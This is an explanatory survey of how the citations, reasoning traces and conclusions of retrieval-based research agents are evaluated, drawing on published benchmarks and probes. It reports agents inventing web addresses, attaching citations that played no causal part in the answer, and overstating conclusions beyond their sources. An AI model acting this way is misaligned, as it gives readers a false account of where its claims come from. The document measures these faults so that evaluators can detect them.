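# Evaluating the reasoning and explanations of language-model agents that retrieve information

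## What a retrieval-augmented agent produces and what can be judged in it

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that issues searches, reads the results and decides what to do next before it answers. People use such agents for factual questions and, increasingly, for long reports with citations; an agent that writes these reports is called a deep research agent. Besides an answer, each run produces a record of the searches, the retrieved text, the reasoning the model wrote along the way and, usually, citations. These extra parts appear to show that the answer is supported, and evaluators try to establish whether it is or whether the citations and reasoning only read well.

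### From one search to a loop

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia. They separated the generator's parametric memory, which is what a model knows from training without looking anything up, from the index, which people can inspect and replace. Given a question x, a retriever assigns each passage z a probability, and the generator then assigns a probability to an answer y from the question and the passage together. In the simpler of their two versions, the system adds up the results over the few best passages:

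p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The factor p(y | x, z) depends on both the passage and the generator's training, and the formula doesn't separate the two contributions. Lewis and colleagues observed that their system could give a correct answer even when no retrieved passage contained it. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy answers out of passages. It helps accuracy, but it also makes it harder to tell where an answer came from.

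An agent often needs more than one search to answer a question. When a question links several facts, the first passage supplies the name that the second query must contain, so the model cannot write the second query until it has read the first result (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*). The agent therefore works in a loop. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this loop its usual form, a cycle of thought, action and observation. An action, such as a Wikipedia search, returns an observation. A thought returns no observation and changes nothing outside the model, but it becomes part of the text from which the model generates everything that follows.

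In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, the model writes its reasoning between one pair of markers and a search query between another. When the query is complete, the model stops generating text. The surrounding software sends the query to a search engine and inserts the results into the text, and the model continues from there. The run ends when the model writes an answer between a final pair of markers or reaches its limit on actions. The full record of such a run (written reasoning, searches, retrieved text and answer) is its trace. Researchers also call the written reasoning a chain of thought.

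*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of system. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation follows a fixed workflow, search agents plan flexibly over many steps but return short answers, and deep research agents plan in the same way but return reports. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* promises users citations and a summary of the model's thinking, and the *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) says that a second model writes this summary. Users therefore read one model's account of another model's written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, Anthropic's Claude Research has a lead agent, several search agents and a separate citation agent. In a design like that, the agent that adds a citation may not be the one that found the source.

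### Training on the answer

Many search agents learn by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In Search-R1 the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 if it does not. *ReSearch* (2025) gives partial credit for words shared with the reference, along with a reward for correct format. If the reference is "Tessel" and the agent answers "River Tessel", exact match gives 0, while word overlap gives 2/3, since half the agent's words are right and no reference word is missing. Both rewards depend on the answer, and Jayadas and colleagues, who train their model the same way, do not score any intermediate step.

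Their training method compares each run with a group of runs on the same question. A run's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Two runs that end in the same right answer get the same advantage, even if one worked through the documents and the other guessed. The update applies to every token the model wrote in the run, so a lucky guess reinforces the reasoning and queries that came with it. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chaining the Evidence* that such a reward does not penalize either shortcuts that ignore some of the question's conditions or invented facts that happen to lead to the right answer.

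Some newer rewards cover more of the trace. Zhang and colleagues break each question into single facts and have a model check whether the cited pages support each one and whether the facts connect to the answer. This part of the reward counts only when the answer is right. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also includes citation support in its reward, and OpenAI's system card describes a model that grades open-ended tasks against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. However, an agent could receive the full reward for citation support without using the cited pages to reach its answer, by recalling the answer from parametric memory and then finding a page that agrees with it.

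### The Velden Library: an invented example

An agent is asked, "Which river runs through the birthplace of the architect of the Velden Library?" The library, architect, town and river are all invented. A successful run might look like this.

| Step | Written reasoning | Search | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The architect's name comes first. | Velden Library architect | Document 1: "Ana Ruiz designed the Velden Library, which opened in 1994." |
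| 2 | The architect is Ana Ruiz. The birthplace is still missing. | Ana Ruiz architect birthplace | Document 2: "Born in Corvane, Ruiz studied engineering before turning to architecture." |
| 3 | Ruiz comes from Corvane, so the question is which river runs through Corvane. | river in Corvane | Document 3: "The Tessel runs through Corvane from north to south." |
| 4 | The Tessel runs through Corvane, so it is the river in the question. | none | none |

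The agent answers that the river is the Tessel, which runs through Corvane, and cites document 3. An evaluator can ask at least seven separate questions about this run:

- Is the answer right? This takes a reference answer and nothing from the rest of the trace.
- Does the source support the answer? The evaluator reads document 3 and compares it with the claim. How the agent reached the claim does not matter.
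- Did the agent use the source? If the link between Corvane and the Tessel was already in parametric memory, the model might have written the same sentence with document 3 left blank.
- Does each step follow from what came before? In step 3 the model names Corvane, and document 2 provides the town. Had the model named Corvane before the second search, the statement would have been true but ungrounded. Groundedness is the degree to which the text retrieved so far supports the factual content of a reasoning step.
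- Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer? The trace runs from architect to town to river. The model could have reached "Tessel" from a loose association between the library and the river in its training text, and written out the orderly chain all the same.
- Did the question need a search? A closed-book baseline, which is the model's score on the same questions with no search and no documents, gives part of the reply. The other part concerns depth: if one page about the library also mentions the river of the architect's home town, a question that appears to need three searches needs one.
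- Would the answer change if the evidence did? The evaluator can replace document 3 with a version in which the river is the Orle and run the agent again. Such a controlled change to a document, task or trace is an intervention. An agent that relies on its documents should now answer "the Orle", or at least report a conflict.

A careful reader with the trace and a reference answer can determine whether the answer is right, whether the source supports it and whether each step follows. The other four questions concern the process that produced the text, and different processes can produce the same text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the capital of Germany. One model may read "Berlin" in a document and cite it, while another recalls "Berlin" from memory and cites the same document because it matches.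 Their outputs are identical, so an evaluator can only tell them apart by changing something and running the model again, or by examining the model's internals.

Even when reading traces could settle a question, there are usually too many for people to read, so evaluators use one of two kinds of program for much of the work. An entailment model classifies whether one text follows from another, for instance whether "the Tessel runs through Corvane" follows from document 3. A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares the output of another, and evaluators need to check its verdicts against cases where the right verdict is known.

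### Support, faithfulness and plausibility

A source supports a claim when its text gives sufficient grounds for the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test of whether an ordinary reader, given a source P and a sentence s, would agree that "According to P, s". The sentence first has to make sense on its own, so a bare "the Tessel" becomes "the Tessel runs through Corvane", and the reader takes it as of a stated time. P may consist of several passages, which the reader may combine. Documents 1, 2 and 3 together support the claim that the Tessel runs through the birthplace of the library's architect, but document 3 alone does not, because it mentions neither Ruiz nor the library. An evaluator who checks the citation to document 3 therefore has to decide whether it is for that claim or for the claim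 that the Tessel runs through Corvane.

A document can support a false claim. If document 3 is mistaken and Corvane lies on another river, the claim is false, but the document still supports it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of sources to other measures.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a citation or explanation reflects what produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it this way for explanations of language systems in general, and argues that it should be a matter of degree because any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what the model did. Wallat and colleagues apply the idea to citations. They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term post-rationalization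 when the causal effect is missing, meaning that the model produced the answer first and then attached a citation that played no part in producing it.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because a person who could see how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. To show the danger, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

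The Velden run shows how a citation can have some of the three properties (support, faithfulness and plausibility) without the others. Suppose the agent would have named the Tessel whatever document 3 contained. The citation is then not faithful, even though the document supports the claim and the reader finds the citation convincing. Suppose instead that the third search found only a page about the Tessel Bridge in Corvane, and that the model guessed the river's name from the bridge and cited the page. This citation reflects quite accurately where the answer came from, but it gives poor support, since a bridge can as easily be named after a person as after a river. Wallat and colleagues would not call it faithful, because their definition includes support. Separating the two lets an evaluator report which one failed. Plausibility can also fail alone. If document 3 were a page from a drainage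 register, the agent might have relied on it entirely, and a hurried reader might still have preferred a well-designed travel site.

### One word for several properties

Papers in this field use the word "faithfulness" for at least three different properties, and a score for one is not evidence of another.

Some papers define faithfulness as support from the retrieved text. In *Ragas* (2023), an answer is faithful if a reader could infer its claims from that text. A looser definition requires only that the answer not contradict the text. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a scoring tool based on this looser definition, and notes that an answer written without any documents scores as almost perfectly faithful because there is nothing for it to contradict.

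Others mean consistency between the parts of a trace. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks whether each search follows from a gap in the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the results properly, and whether the last block of reasoning supports the answer. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examines whether a poker-playing agent's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches that decision. Wang describes these as internal-consistency checks, which can be made without knowing the best move.

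The third meaning, used by Jacovi and Goldberg and by Wallat and colleagues, is causal. A definition can also combine meanings. For example, *RFEval* (2026) calls a model's reasoning faithful only if the reasoning is consistent and causally influences the output.

If an agent already had the Tessel in memory but still wrote the trace above, it would count as faithful under the *Ragas* definition. It could also pass all three of Zhou and colleagues' checks, but its citation would be unfaithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition.

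Even when evaluators agree on the causal meaning, their tests can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines explanations that mark the important parts of a model's input, and shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The sufficiency test keeps only the marked part and checks whether the model still favours its original output. The comprehensiveness test deletes the marked part and checks whether support for that output drops. The paper does not study agent traces, but the same problem could easily arise in them. Suppose document 2 also mentioned that the Tessel runs through Corvane. The agent could then name the river from document 3 alone, so citing document 3 does well on sufficiency. But the agent could also name the river with document 3 deleted, so the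 citation does badly on comprehensiveness. Which result should count depends on whether the citation means that document 3 was enough for the answer or that the agent could not have answered without it.

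## Whether cited sources support what the agent says

Whether a source supports the claim it is cited for is the easiest thing to test about a citation. But a deep research agent can put more than a hundred citations in one report, so software does most of the checking.

### How the checking works

In the usual pipeline, software splits the agent's report into claims, pairs each claim with its citations and fetches the cited pages. A judge, usually a language model, then decides whether each page supports its claim. The judge's errors carry over into the score.

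Evaluators differ on what counts as one claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which had people check the answers of four early AI search engines, treats each sentence as a claim. Under this rule, a sentence that makes two claims, such as "Ruiz was born in Corvane, which lies on the Tessel", fails if its sources support only one of them. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract statements from the agent's report, each with the web address cited for it. If several statements with the same address describe the same fact, the model keeps only one, so an agent cannot raise its total by repeating itself.

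They also differ on which sentences a citation covers. Liu and colleagues apply a citation only to the sentence that contains it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, a study from PwC, also apply it to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. If a three-sentence paragraph ends with one citation, and the cited page supports only the last sentence, Liu and colleagues would record one correct citation and two uncited sentences, while Onweller and colleagues would record three claim-citation pairs, two of them unsupported.

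### Citation precision and recall

Liu and colleagues defined two measures that later work has built on. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements. Suppose the agent in the invented Velden Library run writes an answer of four sentences:

| Sentence | Cites | Support |
|---|---|---|
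| Ana Ruiz designed the Velden Library. | Document 1 | Full |
| Ruiz was born in Corvane, which lies on the Tessel. | Documents 2 and 3 | Half from each document, full from both together |
| The library has won two national prizes. | Document 1 | None; the document does not mention prizes |
| It is the largest library in the region. | Nothing | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. For precision, Liu and colleagues count every citation that fully supports its sentence. They also count a citation that supports only part of its sentence, provided that the sentence's citations support all of it together and none of them does so alone. This lets an agent combine sources without a penalty. In the example, one citation gives full support and two qualify as partial support:

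precision = (1 + 2) / 4 = 75%

The harmonic mean of the two measures, called F1, is 2 · 0.75 · 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6.

An agent can improve precision without becoming more reliable. If it deleted the citation for the prizes, precision would rise to 3/3, but the claim about the prizes would remain in the answer without a source. An agent could also cite every page it found for every sentence. Recall could only go up, but most of the citations would be irrelevant, so precision would fall sharply. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues found an average recall of 51.5% and an average precision of 74.5%. The search engines they tested are long out of date, but the definitions of recall and precision are still useful.

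The same answer and documents can get very different scores depending on how the evaluation treats partial support. A judge that looked at one sentence and one document at a time, and accepted only full support, would pass just one of the four citations in the example, for a precision of 25%. If the pipeline first split the second sentence into its two claims and matched each with its own document, precision would be 75% again.

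Du and colleagues tested agents on 100 research tasks written by specialists, using two measures. Citation accuracy, a form of precision, is the share of extracted pairs of statement and cited page in which the page supports the statement. Effective citations is the average number of supported pairs per task. In 2025, Perplexity's deep research agent had an accuracy of 90% with 31 effective citations per task, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had 81% with 111. On those figures, a typical Gemini report contained about 25 unsupported citations, and a typical Perplexity report three or four. Gemini had more effective citations despite its lower accuracy, mostly because it cited so much more.

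Neither measure counts statements without a citation, so a report could add fifty unsourced claims without lowering either score. Evaluators still use both measures. For example, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), published in October, uses them to score citations in long reports.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) assess uncited statements as well as cited ones. For each answer they fill in two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source the agent lists. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it, whether or not the agent cited them there. In their worked example, the agent makes seven citations, four of them to sources that support the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7. The support grid has ten marks, so citation thoroughness is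 4/10. Thoroughness is stricter than recall. If three listed sources each support a statement and the agent cites only one, recall treats the statement as fully supported, while thoroughness gives credit for one mark out of three. The grids also show which statements no listed source supports.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine systems in August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 in deep research mode had a citation accuracy of 79%, and 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. YouChat's deep research mode had a citation accuracy of 72%, but 75% of its relevant statements had no support. An evaluator who measured only citation accuracy would have rated the two systems as nearly equal.

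Some of the other figures need more caution. Perplexity's deep research mode scored 97.5% for unsupported statements and 58% for citation accuracy, which is hard to reconcile unless most of its accurate citations were for statements the pipeline had classed as irrelevant to the question. The paper also gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in its text. The judge's decisions about support had a correlation of 0.62 with people's decisions on the same 100 cases, which the paper describes as moderate.

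### Working links and unsupported claims

A citation can look sound without supporting the claim it accompanies. Onweller and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether the link works, whether the page is about the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates. Their results, published in May 2026, cover 14 models and what they describe as 130 research queries. The queries come from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

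For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a relevant page. The share of citations that supported the agent's claim was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4, where almost all links worked and 94% of citations were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim. A reader who finds that a cited page is on the right topic therefore still knows little about whether it supports the claim. For the three open-weight models, between 24% and 51% of citations supported the claim, and these models produced a report with usable citations for only 17% to 40% of the queries.

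It is unclear how many queries these scores are based on. Several of the success rates in the paper, such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 queries, but all of them are possible with 30. Each model may therefore have answered far fewer than 130 queries, which would make small differences between models unreliable.

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more searching improves citations. They set seven different limits on the number of tool calls (searches and other actions) and measured two models at each limit.

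| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22. The paper reports an average fall of about 42%, but this is the mean of those two numbers, so the unit should be percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost almost four fifths of its initial score and Claude Opus 4.6 a little over a quarter. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout.

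Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more sources is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. A report written after 150 tool calls probably makes more claims than one written after two, and more specific ones, which are harder to support. The starting scores are also uncertain because the paper does not give the number of citations at each number of tool calls. A score of 80.0% could come from as few as five citations, and 78.6% from as few as 14. Claude Opus 4.6's slow decline from 10 calls onwards is better evidence of a trend than GPT-5.4's steep drop between 2 and 10 calls.

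Three features of the scoring could make all these support figures too low:

- The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which is less than two pages of print. The paper does not state how much text the judge of facts received. If the same limit applied, that judge would have failed any claim whose support came later in the page, as it often would in a long report or scientific article.
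- The judge of facts gave 0 when the page contradicted the claim, when the fact was absent from the page and when the judge was uncertain. A support rate of 48% therefore does not mean that the other 52% of claims were false, or even that the sources disagreed with them. The published scores do not separate the three outcomes.
- An end-of-passage citation had to support every uncited sentence before it, including sentences for which the model may never have intended it.

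These features could also exaggerate the decline with search depth. If deeper searches lead an agent to cite longer documents, or to write longer passages between citations, the score will fall even if the agent matches facts to sources just as well. To rule this out, an evaluator could give the judge whole pages and report the average length of the cited documents at each search depth. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but a person who saw the same shortened text would have missed the same evidence.

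These figures are lower than the 78 to 90% that Du and colleagues found for deep research agents a year earlier, but the models and the rules for extracting claims and assigning citations also differ. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents have become worse.

### Dead and invented addresses

A judge can assess only the pages that the software fetches. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited web addresses worked. They requested each address and looked up any that failed in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a failed address stale if the archive had a copy, because the page had once existed, and hallucinated if it had none, because the model had probably made the address up.

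In answers from ten systems to the DeepResearch Bench tasks, between 5 and 18% of addresses failed, and between 3 and 13% were hallucinated in this sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates of both, at 18.5% and 13.3%. OpenAI's deep research agent had rates of 10.1% and 3.5%, so most of its dead links had once led to real pages. Four OpenAI models with ordinary web search had no stale addresses, so every dead link they gave was apparently invented.

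Rao and colleagues report that 10.7% of the web addresses from two deep research agents were hallucinated, against 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the deep research agents' addresses, and the rate for OpenAI's agent was below the average for the models with ordinary search. The difference therefore comes from one product and is weak evidence about deep research agents in general. In a second test, on expert questions from 32 fields, the share of failing addresses ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

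The archive test wrongly counts a real page as hallucinated if the archive never copied it. But Rao and colleagues did not count addresses that returned an "access forbidden" message as failures, and when they opened a sample of these in a real browser, almost all belonged to working sites that block automated visitors. They describe their rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable for failing links but less clear for invented ones, since gaps in the archive raise that rate.

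Most of the models in the study date from 2025, and some newer ones do much better. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed. Rao and colleagues found that dead links are fairly easy to repair. They gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of failing links dropped below 1% for all three models, including GPT-5.1, which started at 16.0% and ended at 0.6%. The tool checks only that a page exists, so it can't detect claims that the cited page doesn't support.

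If an evaluator leaves dead links out of a support score, the score will be too high. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 18 of which lead nowhere, and 66 of the remaining 82 support their claims. The support rate is 66% if the dead links are counted and 80% (66/82) if they are left out. Leaving them out also lets an agent raise its score by inventing sources, because replacing a page that doesn't support its claim with a made-up address removes a failure from the calculation.

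Counting every unreadable page as a failure would be too harsh. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the web addresses in their study, because the pages were missing or behind a paywall, and they excluded them all. This probably makes the agents' citations look more accurate than they are. It also makes too many statements look unsupported, because a statement whose only good source is behind a paywall will appear to have none. Evaluations would be more informative if they reported separate shares for supported citations, unsupported citations, pages that exist but cannot be read, and addresses that were probably invented.

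### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A report can mislead even if every link works and every cited page supports the sentence beside it, because a claim-by-claim check does not compare the report's conclusions with everything its sources contain. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found one sign of this in answers to the 168 debate questions in their set, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. They called an answer one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against the position in the question. GPT-5 in deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 55% of these questions, even though it had the best citation scores of the deep research agents.

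In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence allows. In one example, a report concluded that using three techniques together would keep a very large model fast. The evidence showed that each technique can reduce cost in certain settings, but nobody had tested the combination. A judge that checked each technique separately could pass all three.

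The SmoothScore method has five steps. The example used to illustrate it is a report predicting that reinforcement learning, especially with rewards that a program can check, will become a mainstream part of training reasoning models.

1. A model extracts the report's conclusive claims, usually four to eight of them, and keeps the hedges and limits that the report attached to each.
2. Two further passes go through the full text of every document the report cites. One collects evidence that supports the claim, and the other, the sceptical pass, collects evidence that contradicts or limits it. For the claim about reinforcement learning, they found 61 supporting and 77 opposing items.
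3. A model works out which aspects of the claim the documents bear on, and merges duplicates. In the example, these include the gains on tasks with checkable answers, the reliability of the checking programs and the cost.
4. A model assigns each item of evidence to the aspect it concerns, whichever side it favours. Under gains on checkable tasks there were 31 supporting items, including a model whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. There were nine opposing items, including a system that solved 84% of its geometry problems by relying mainly on other methods.
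5. A judge scores the claim from 1 to 5 according to the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence. A score of 1 means that no change is needed, and 2 means that a caveat should be added. At 3, the main point survives but its scope or certainty has to change. At 4, the conclusion needs to be much narrower or openly mixed, and at 5 a different conclusion has to replace it.

The example scored 2. There was more opposing than supporting evidence, but most of the opposing evidence concerned the method's limits, and a method can become mainstream despite its limits. This is why the judge does not simply count the items on each side.

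Singha Roy and colleagues applied SmoothScore to seven systems on four sets of research questions. Four of the systems are general models with web search (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5), one is a commercial agent (Gemini Deep Research), and two are open research agents (DR Tulu and QUEST). The middle two columns give ranges across the four sets. The last column covers only ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research.

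| System | Mean score | Claims scored 3 or higher | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 0.5% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | not measurable |

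Even for the best systems, about a quarter of the main conclusions needed a material change. Nearly all of Gemini Deep Research's did, and 22 to 35% of its main conclusions, depending on the set, scored 4 or 5. Scores of 5 were rare for most systems, so the typical fault is exaggeration rather than invention. Systems overclaimed more when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, since agents tend to drop qualifications when they have to choose.

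The ranking of systems is more reliable than the percentages. Two of the paper's authors scored 73 claims by hand without knowing which system had produced them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with one of them about as often. But of the claims GPT-5 scored 3 or higher, that annotator scored only 62% that high. GPT-5 also gave lower scores than the annotator to Gemini and DR Tulu, and higher scores to Luna, which comes from the same company as GPT-5. Two judges from other companies ranked these three systems in the same order as GPT-5, though they gave all three higher scores.

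SmoothScore also can't detect when a report lacks relevant evidence, because the judge considers only the documents the report cites. An agent could cite three studies in favour of a treatment, miss or leave out five against it, and still score a perfect 1. Testing for this would require evidence from outside the report, such as an expert's list of the studies a good answer should take into account.

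One likely cause of overclaiming is that agents cite pages they have barely seen. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. For the rest, it relied on extracts in the search results, which had a median length of 585 characters. Such an extract is likely to contain a study's main finding, but the conditions and exceptions often appear further down the page. The figures for the two Claude models are less informative because their search tool encrypts the page content it returns, so an outside observer cannot tell how much text the models received.

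The table shows no simple link between opening cited pages and avoiding exaggeration. QUEST opened 74% of its cited pages and still overclaimed more than Luna. However, QUEST does not read the pages directly. A second model reads each page and passes on extracts selected to match QUEST's stated search goal, which could easily remove the qualifications needed to report a source accurately.

Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their ResearcherBench reports again under three conditions. In one, the model received the full text of the documents it had originally cited. In another, it searched the web as usual but was told to state the conditions of each result, mention disagreements between sources and not combine findings into a stronger conclusion. In the third, it had both the documents and the instructions. The share of Luna's claims that scored 3 or higher fell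 from 29% to 26% with the instructions, 23% with the documents and 12% with both. For Sonnet 5, it fell from 61% to 44% with the instructions, 51% with the documents and 25% with both. The reports written with both were longer than the originals but contained slightly fewer conclusive claims. In the cases the paper compares side by side, the revised claims often kept the same main point and added the limits stated in the sources.

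## Whether the agent used the sources it cites

An agent can cite a page that fully supports a claim without having used that page to produce the claim. Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the agent retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. An evaluator can check the first two conditions by reading the trace. The third needs a separate test, because a model that remembers the capital of Germany can give the same answer and citation as one that read it in the document.

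A support check can detect some cases of post-rationalization. If a retrieved document only praises Berlin's nightlife, a model that matches words might cite it for the claim about the capital, and the check would catch the error. But if the model happens to cite a document that states the fact, the citation passes the check.

Wallat and colleagues derive two predictions from their definition. An evaluator can test both by changing the documents and running the model again. If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant facts in the cited document should change the statement or make the model rely on other evidence or its memory. Adding irrelevant material should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues test the second prediction with their planting probe.

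### Planting words in another passage

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give a real example of the probe:

1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it names Heath Ledger and cites passage 1, from the article on Ledger.
2. The evaluator copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the answer did not cite. Here the words "Heath Ledger plays the" go at the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
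3. The model answers the same question again, with the article on Ledger still among the five passages. It names Ledger as before but now cites passage 4.

Passage 1 states the fact directly, and the planted words do not form a sentence, so the switch is hard to explain if the model chose its citations based on meaning.

Wallat and colleagues ran the original version on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. When they planted a phrase in a random document, the model cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases. This rose to 55% for documents that the answer already cited for something else, and 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited. The paper's main claim was that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

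That number is now mainly of historical interest. It describes one model from 2024, and two features of the method probably raised it. Wallat and colleagues counted only the runs in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer. With random documents, 936 of 1,344 runs met this condition, and 116 of those cited the planted document. If none of the discarded runs cited it, the rate over all runs would be 9% instead of 12%. Command R+ could also attach several citations to one statement, so it could cite a planted document alongside the original. Khan and Bhuyan score every run and allow exactly one citation per sentence.

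### Subtracting what happens with nothing planted

A model might cite the doctored passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan, whose study dates from September 2026, therefore added a control. They compare each planted run with the same context minus the planted words, and call the difference the attributable rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

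In their main variant, they plant four words in a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. A program then finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original claim and records whether that sentence cites the doctored passage. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, on Natural Questions. With the words planted, 52 of 371 claims cited the doctored passage, and without them none did:

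52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0%

The zero follows from the design. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and because the model always picks the most likely next token, it writes the original answer again. Khan and Bhuyan chose the passage because that answer did not cite it for this claim. In this variant the control changes nothing, but it confirms that the whole 14.0% comes from the planted words.

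A second variant replaces an uncited passage with one from a different question and inserts the words into it. Because this changes both the passage and the words, the control requires separate runs. In those control runs, the models cited the substituted passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

The control matters most when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The raw rates in this variant were high, with between 79 and 90% of the new answers citing the doctored passage across four sets of questions. But the count accepted a citation anywhere in the answer, and Khan and Bhuyan had chosen only passages that were already cited before the planting, so the control rate is 100%. Subtracting it gives a negative number, because a rerun can lose an existing citation but cannot raise the rate above 100%.

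These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions. The last two rows use the same 69 cases and differ only in what counts as citing the passage.

| Where the words go | What counts | Words planted | Nothing planted | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage, not cited | Citation for the same claim | 52/371 | 0/371 | +14.0 |
| Passage from another question | Citation for the same claim | 40/371 | 0/371 | +10.8 |
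| Passage cited for another sentence | Citation anywhere | 58/69 | 69/69 | −15.9 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | Citation for the same claim | 9/69 | 0/69 | +13.0 |

Under the stricter count, the rate drops from 84% (58/69) to 13%, close to the rates for the other variants. Publishing only the raw count would have overstated the problem about sixfold.

### Search-trained agents and their base model

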